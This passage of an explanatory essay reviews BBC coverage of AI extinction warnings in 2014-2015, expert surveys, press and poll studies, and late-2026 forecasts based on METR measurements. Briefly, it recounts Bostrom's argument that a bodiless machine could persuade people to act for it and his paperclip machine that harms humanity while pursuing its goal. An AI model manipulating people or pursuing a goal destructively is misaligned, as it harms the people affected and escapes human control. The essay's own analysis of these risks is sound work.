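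In her last answer Bryson said that human culture was already doing many of the things Bostrom predicted of machines. People were taking over the planet's living matter without noticing, while the number of wild animals collapsed. She said AI might help people understand this and live more sustainably. Bostrom had said something similar about humanity in the blog interview, though Bryson presented her point as disagreement. He had compared humanity to a school bus full of squabbling children, speeding down a mountain road with nobody in the driver's seat. They differed over whether AI would help people take control of where they were heading. Bostrom did not reply because Kuenssberg had run out of time.

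### The survey of experts

Bostrom told Newsnight that nobody knew how far off human-level machines were. He cited a survey of "some of the world's leading AI experts", in which the median date for a 50 per cent chance of such machines was 2045 or 2050, depending on the group of experts.

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, they asked four groups when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science in the meantime.

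| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
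| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Bostrom's dates were roughly right. None of the groups had a median of 2045, and the combined figure was 2040, so he made human-level AI sound slightly further away than he could have.

The description "leading AI experts" is more doubtful. It suits the most-cited authors, but only 29 of them replied. The largest group of replies came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants believed the field should aim for it. They gave the earliest date and the highest chance of catastrophe. Both conference groups came from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Some people belonged to more than one group, and their answers count once in each.

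People who thought the subject was foolish may not have replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. Those answers didn't suggest that the missing experts expected later dates, but three are too few to be sure.

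Their paper also reports results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 41 per cent of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing most jobs, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the answers depend on the wording and on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts rather than produce reliable forecasts, which is consistent with Bostrom's "nobody knows" on Newsnight.

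### The Inquiry, Analysis and HARDtalk

On 13 January 2015, the day after the BBC reported the open letter, the World Service devoted an edition of The Inquiry to AI. The description of BBC World Service's *Should we Fear Artificial Intelligence?* (2015) promised "expert witnesses" on the threat, the opportunities and "how we might avoid being turned into paperclips". One witness was Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who linked to the full interview from Calo's *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*

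Radio 4's Analysis followed on 23 February, presented by Helena Merriman. Its entry in the BBC's programme index ends with almost the same line about paperclips, so it may well have been a longer version of the World Service programme. The entry also describes scientists urging programmers to make machines that promote good as well as smarter ones, which is a fair summary of the open letter and much better than "rein in AI research".

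Neither description names Bostrom as a guest, although both use his example. Murray Shanahan, who had discussed Hawking's warning on several BBC outlets in December, does not seem to have been in either programme, since the long list of interviews in his *Outreach* includes neither. Bostrom spoke from the BBC's Oxford studio on 17 January, but the interview was with Scott Simon of the American network NPR, as the transcript from the radio station KVPR (2015) shows.

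Bostrom's half-hour HARDtalk appearance aired on 14 September 2015. The BBC wrote in its programme description, *Nick Bostrom, Director of The Future of Humanity Institute* (2015), that HARDtalk's guests are usually evidence of human talent, then suggested that machines might be about to build a "post-human world". Stephen Sackur asked what happens to us "when truly intelligent machines arrive", whereas Bostrom had said "if and when" on Newsnight.

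Later in 2015, the BBC's science editor, David Shukman, compared Bostrom's views with those of people who build robots. In his article, *David Shukman finds out about the safety issues*, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, Bostrom supported AI for its possible uses in medicine, energy and climate change, but compared humanity to a child who has picked up an unexploded bomb. Brett Kennedy of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was not worried, because he knew how hard it was to make a robot do "much of anything". His ape-like robot had come fifth in a Pentagon contest and still needed very specific instructions to open a door. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory thought fears of superintelligence were "greatly exaggerated", though he wanted robots to meet the same safety standards as cars and aircraft.

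Kennedy's first-hand evidence was about robots, but Bostrom had said that the danger lay in a machine's mind rather than its body. A machine without a body might persuade people to act for it. Shukman also cited the expert survey, reporting an even chance of human-level machines "as soon as 2050". That phrase is misleading because 2050 was a median, so about half of the experts behind it had given an earlier year.

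### The Intelligent Machines season

HARDtalk coincided with the start of a month of BBC programmes and articles on AI, most of which dealt with machines that already existed. According to Knox, in *Intelligent Machines month on BBC World News*, Panorama looked at jobs, and the technology programme Click covered software that searched for brain cancer treatments and a customer service system called Amelia. Eric Schmidt of Google wrote an article about why AI was flourishing. The BBC's *Intelligent Machines* collection page also features a farm where ten robots looked after 250 cows, and a discussion of sex with robots. Horvitz's World Service discussion with Cynthia Breazeal was also part of the season.

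The opening article in the BBC's *Intelligent Machines* series compared film robots with real ones, such as the Terminator with a search-and-rescue robot, and Wall-E with a vacuum cleaner. It reassured readers that no AI in development was self-aware and that all except military robots "are programmed to help humankind". This is a reasonable answer to the Terminator films but not to Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip machine does not need self-awareness and its makers presumably meant well.

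Calo came closer to Bostrom's point when discussing the law. In a season article quoted in Stanford CIS's *Intelligent Machines*, Calo imagined a machine in 2050 that demands the right to vote and to reproduce. Because it could copy itself instantly and without limit, granting both rights would wreck democracy. Calo also said that criminal law requires intent, and "these systems don't do things wrong on purpose".

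The balance did differ from December's, when a physicist gave the warning and the creator of a chatbot was the main person to disagree. In September the BBC went to leading AI researchers, several of whom were sceptical or had other concerns. Shanahan was on Radio 4's Today programme and BBC Breakfast on 15 September. Three days later Tech Tent, the World Service's technology programme, came from Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In the episode, *#Intelligent Machines* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook, two of the pioneers of deep learning, discussed the "threats and opportunities" of learning machines. Both had signed the open letter in January.

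LeCun also gave an interview to the BBC's *Intelligent Machines* series, published on 15 September, explaining why he thought Hawking and Musk were wrong about AI destroying humanity. The BBC had broadcast Bostrom's interview the day before, but the article presented LeCun's views as a reply to Hawking and Musk.

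## What did the coverage change, and how do its claims look now?

Nobody seems to have measured what BBC audiences thought of the ten months of coverage that ended with the Intelligent Machines season. But researchers studied newspapers from the same period, and pollsters asked people in Britain and the United States whether they feared AI. The results suggest that worry about losing control of AI was growing well before Hawking's interview, and that only a small share of Britons put AI among the most likely causes of human extinction until after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

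### Newspapers

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied New York Times coverage of AI from January 1986 to May 2016. Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher whose views the BBC had contrasted with Hawking's. He and Ethan Fast searched more than three million articles for paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found just over 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a list. The list included "loss of control", with Skynet, the hostile computer in the Terminator films, as an example.

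The share of articles that mentioned AI rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But by the end, the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

That tripling is based on only 231 mentions in three decades, fewer than eight a year. To avoid missing any, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of its three readers marked it as expressing the fear. They tested this rule on another item, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught did not express the concern. They also trained a program on the readers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise. The trend is therefore probably not limited to one newspaper, though both results depend on the same labels.

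Horvitz had a stake in the subject, since he had worried that public anxiety might slow useful research. He had also been involved in some of the events whose coverage he was counting. The article that the paper quotes to illustrate the fear dates from 2009, five years before Hawking spoke to the BBC, and describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. This was evidently the meeting at Asilomar in California, part of a study that Horvitz chaired with Bart Selman. The paper mentions a front-page story about Asilomar among the events that preceded the rise in coverage, but does not claim to identify the cause.

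Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, gives a rougher count for Britain, based on a news database search for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers. The earliest British article, from 2007, was about a BBC Four series on which Bostrom was a guest.

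The count may understate the effect of the 2014 and 2015 coverage, because "existential risk" is a specialist's phrase. Hawking said "the end of the human race" and Musk said "existential threat", so a newspaper could have reported both men at length without being counted. Nerlich's account of 2015 also starts with a letter from that summer, in which Hawking and more than 1,000 others opposed a "military AI arms race". It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, whereas the January letter did not call for a ban on anything.

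### Opinion polls

The polling firm OnePoll surveyed Britons in April 2014, shortly before Hawking's article in The Independent, and Arbroath's blog post *One in three Britons fear rise of robots* (2014) preserves a report of the results. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s* describes an American poll taken in the fortnight after the BBC interview. Rugg's *Survey Says* covers a poll that Sky News published in September 2015. The British Science Association released another in March 2016, which Michael Szollosy discusses in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In September 2016, YouGov asked Britons about the end of humanity, and it compared their answers with newer ones in *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

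| Date | Country | Question, as reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Britain | Will the rise of the machines threaten the human race? | More than one in three feared so |
| December 2014 | United States | Would full AI lead to the end of humanity? | 27% "probably would", 50% "probably would not" |
| September 2015 | Britain | Could robots wipe out humanity? | Almost half feared so |
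| March 2016 | Britain | Does AI threaten the long-term survival of humanity? | 36% thought so |
| September 2016 | Britain | Which causes of human extinction are likeliest? (choose up to three) | 5% chose robots or AI |

The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. YouGov also ran the British Science Association's survey, according to Business Insider India's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), so the same firm got 36 per cent in March and 5 per cent in September. Opinion can't have moved that far in six months. People will readily agree that AI is a threat when the question mentions no other, but in September they could choose nuclear war or climate change instead. Those came top with 38 and 31 per cent, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people*.

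Of the polls here, only the American one had a question directly about Hawking's claim, but it changed his "could" to "would". He had said that full AI could end the human race, and a respondent who agreed with him might still have answered "probably would not".

More than a third of Britons already feared the machines in April 2014, before Hawking spoke to the BBC, and about the same share did in March 2016, after the coverage. The surveys used different questions, so the coverage may still have had an effect.

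YouGov's question about the most likely causes of extinction is better for tracking opinion over time because the firm has repeated it. The share choosing AI was 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT and new warnings from people who build AI. Nuclear war was still far ahead, at 55 per cent. The series started too late to show any change in 2014 or 2015. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 per cent of British adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, but most of them were "somewhat" concerned, and this was another question that named only one danger.

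Even a sharp rise in fear in December 2014 would not have shown that the BBC caused it, because people were also hearing about AI from other sources. Google had bought DeepMind that January. The film Transcendence had come out in the spring and prompted the Independent article, and Ex Machina reached British cinemas in January 2015. Musk was also warning about AI, and the Financial Times and the news agencies had carried Hawking's warning too. To isolate the BBC's effect, someone would have had to ask the same question of people who saw its coverage and similar people who did not, both before and after the interview.

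### Money and institutions

FLI announced Musk's gift of $10 million on 15 January 2015, three days after the BBC reported the open letter. In July it awarded 37 grants worth about $7 million in total, with money from Musk's gift and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Many of the others funded the kind of technical work that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described in the document attached to the letter.

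Musk's gift came soon after the BBC's coverage, but the coverage almost certainly didn't influence it. He had been recommending Bostrom's book since August and had spoken at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. The BBC's interviews and his donation both came from a small group of people who already knew one another's arguments.

In December 2015, less than a year after the open letter, Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, which was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Musk was one of the letter's most famous signatories, so this would have surprised anyone who had believed the headline about reining in research. Nerlich points out the irony that OpenAI later released ChatGPT, the program that did most to make the old warnings seem urgent.

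The BBC could more plausibly claim some influence in Cambridge. In October 2016 the university opened the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists would study the effects of AI. "I'm glad someone was listening," Hawking told the audience at the launch. He said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. The BBC's report mentioned his interview two years earlier and said that he, Musk, Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had wanted to get the world thinking about AI, and that the opening showed they had succeeded.

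That reading is generous, because the university already had people who wanted to do this work. Huw Price, the new centre's academic director, had earlier co-founded Cambridge's centre on existential risk. Hawking's fame may well have made it easier to raise the money, which Business Insider India put at £10 million, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

At the launch, Margaret Boden told the BBC that she had long seen the need for the debate. She was not worried about imminent extinction, but she was worried about robots that care for old people, which were already in use in Japan and might be dehumanising. "I'm scared of that," she said. The BBC's article ended by calling this sort of problem "rather more urgent than the threat from some future Terminator".

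Many critics of Hawking's warning shared the assumption behind that remark, that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this assumption in a study published in 2025 and found that people who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to the harm it was already doing. The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The study only covers readers' views, and editors and funders might still neglect one danger in favour of another because they have limited space and money.

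### Changes of mind

Rory Cellan-Jones came to take Hawking's warning more seriously than he had at the time. In December 2021, shortly after leaving the BBC, he told the Archives of IT that he had "kind of" shared the view of those who found the warning slightly hysterical. The BBC was then broadcasting Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures on AI. Cellan-Jones said that Russell's field "very much is" AI and that Russell told interesting stories about why people should be worried now.

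Cellan-Jones then retold the story of Rutherford dismissing nuclear energy just before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell and his co-authors had used it in January 2015, in the research document that accompanied the open letter, but the BBC's article on the letter didn't mention it. Some of the best support for Hawking's warning had therefore been available from an AI researcher within six weeks of the interview.

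Cellan-Jones also remembered Hawking's claim as stronger than it was. He recalled Hawking saying that general AI "will mean" the end of the human race, but Hawking had said "could". Cellan-Jones did not say that he now agreed with the claim. He described himself as an optimist who worried mainly about the power of a few American technology companies. When the conversation turned to trust in computers, he brought up the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted innocent postmasters because a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, showed money missing.

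Geoffrey Hinton, who had discussed the threats and opportunities of learning machines on the BBC in 2015, left Google in May 2023 and warned of the existential risk from AI. At the end of that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

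Gates and Horvitz, who was by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, both signed the 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. This was hardly a change for Gates, who had put himself in the "camp that is concerned" eight years earlier. Horvitz had moved further. He had always wanted the danger studied, so he could sign despite his earlier doubts about doomsday scenarios, but he had previously treated extinction as one of many anxieties that deserved attention even if they proved unwarranted. The BBC had exaggerated the difference between the two men in its original coverage, and by 2023 that difference had mostly disappeared.

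### The forecasts in late 2026

Many of those who played down the danger in 2014 and 2015 argued that human-level AI was a long way off. Some of their forecasts can now be checked.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, using a large set of mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the figure for public models at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

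Models are weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the old forecasts because those were about AI doing most human work, much of which requires judgement.

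In December 2014 Murray Shanahan doubted that anyone would build human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He was right about the first ten years, which ended in December 2024. His forecast for the second ten, which end in 2034, looks much less likely to prove right than it did then.

Ben Medlock of SwiftKey gave no date for full AI, but he advised people to take talk of its being imminent with a big pinch of salt. That was good advice, because 12 years later nobody has built a machine that matches people in every area. His reasoning has held up less well. He said that machines had managed single tasks such as translation, and that copying the brain was much further off. Developers have since built systems that can translate, write programs and hold a conversation without copying the brain. They used a method he did not mention, training very large models to predict the next piece of text, which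 is a much larger-scale version of what SwiftKey's software did for Hawking. The narrow AI shown at Hawking's launch event was therefore more closely related to general-purpose AI than anyone quoted that day suggested.

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the experts' combined median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040. That forecast is still unresolved, and an earlier arrival would not contradict it, since an even chance *by* 2040 includes all the years before it. The experts' median date for a 10 per cent chance was 2022.

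Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. They all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

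They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

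This estimate bears on the weakest step in Hawking's argument, his claim that a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate. AI now appears to be speeding up AI development, which is part of what he predicted. But a single estimate of the current speed cannot show that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. Nothing has yet taken off "on its own" either, since people at Anthropic still direct the work.

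Gates's forecast is the hardest to score because he counted his "few decades" from a first stage that he did not date. If that stage began with the chatbots of the early 2020s, the danger would arrive around mid-century. Lifland and his co-authors expect a gap of years rather than decades. If they are right, Gates was too relaxed about the timing, the opposite of what Popular Science accused him of in 2015.

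Their own forecast of superhuman AI will be tested first, by the end of 2027, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments or companies did, the forecast might turn out wrong because people had acted on warnings like Hawking's.
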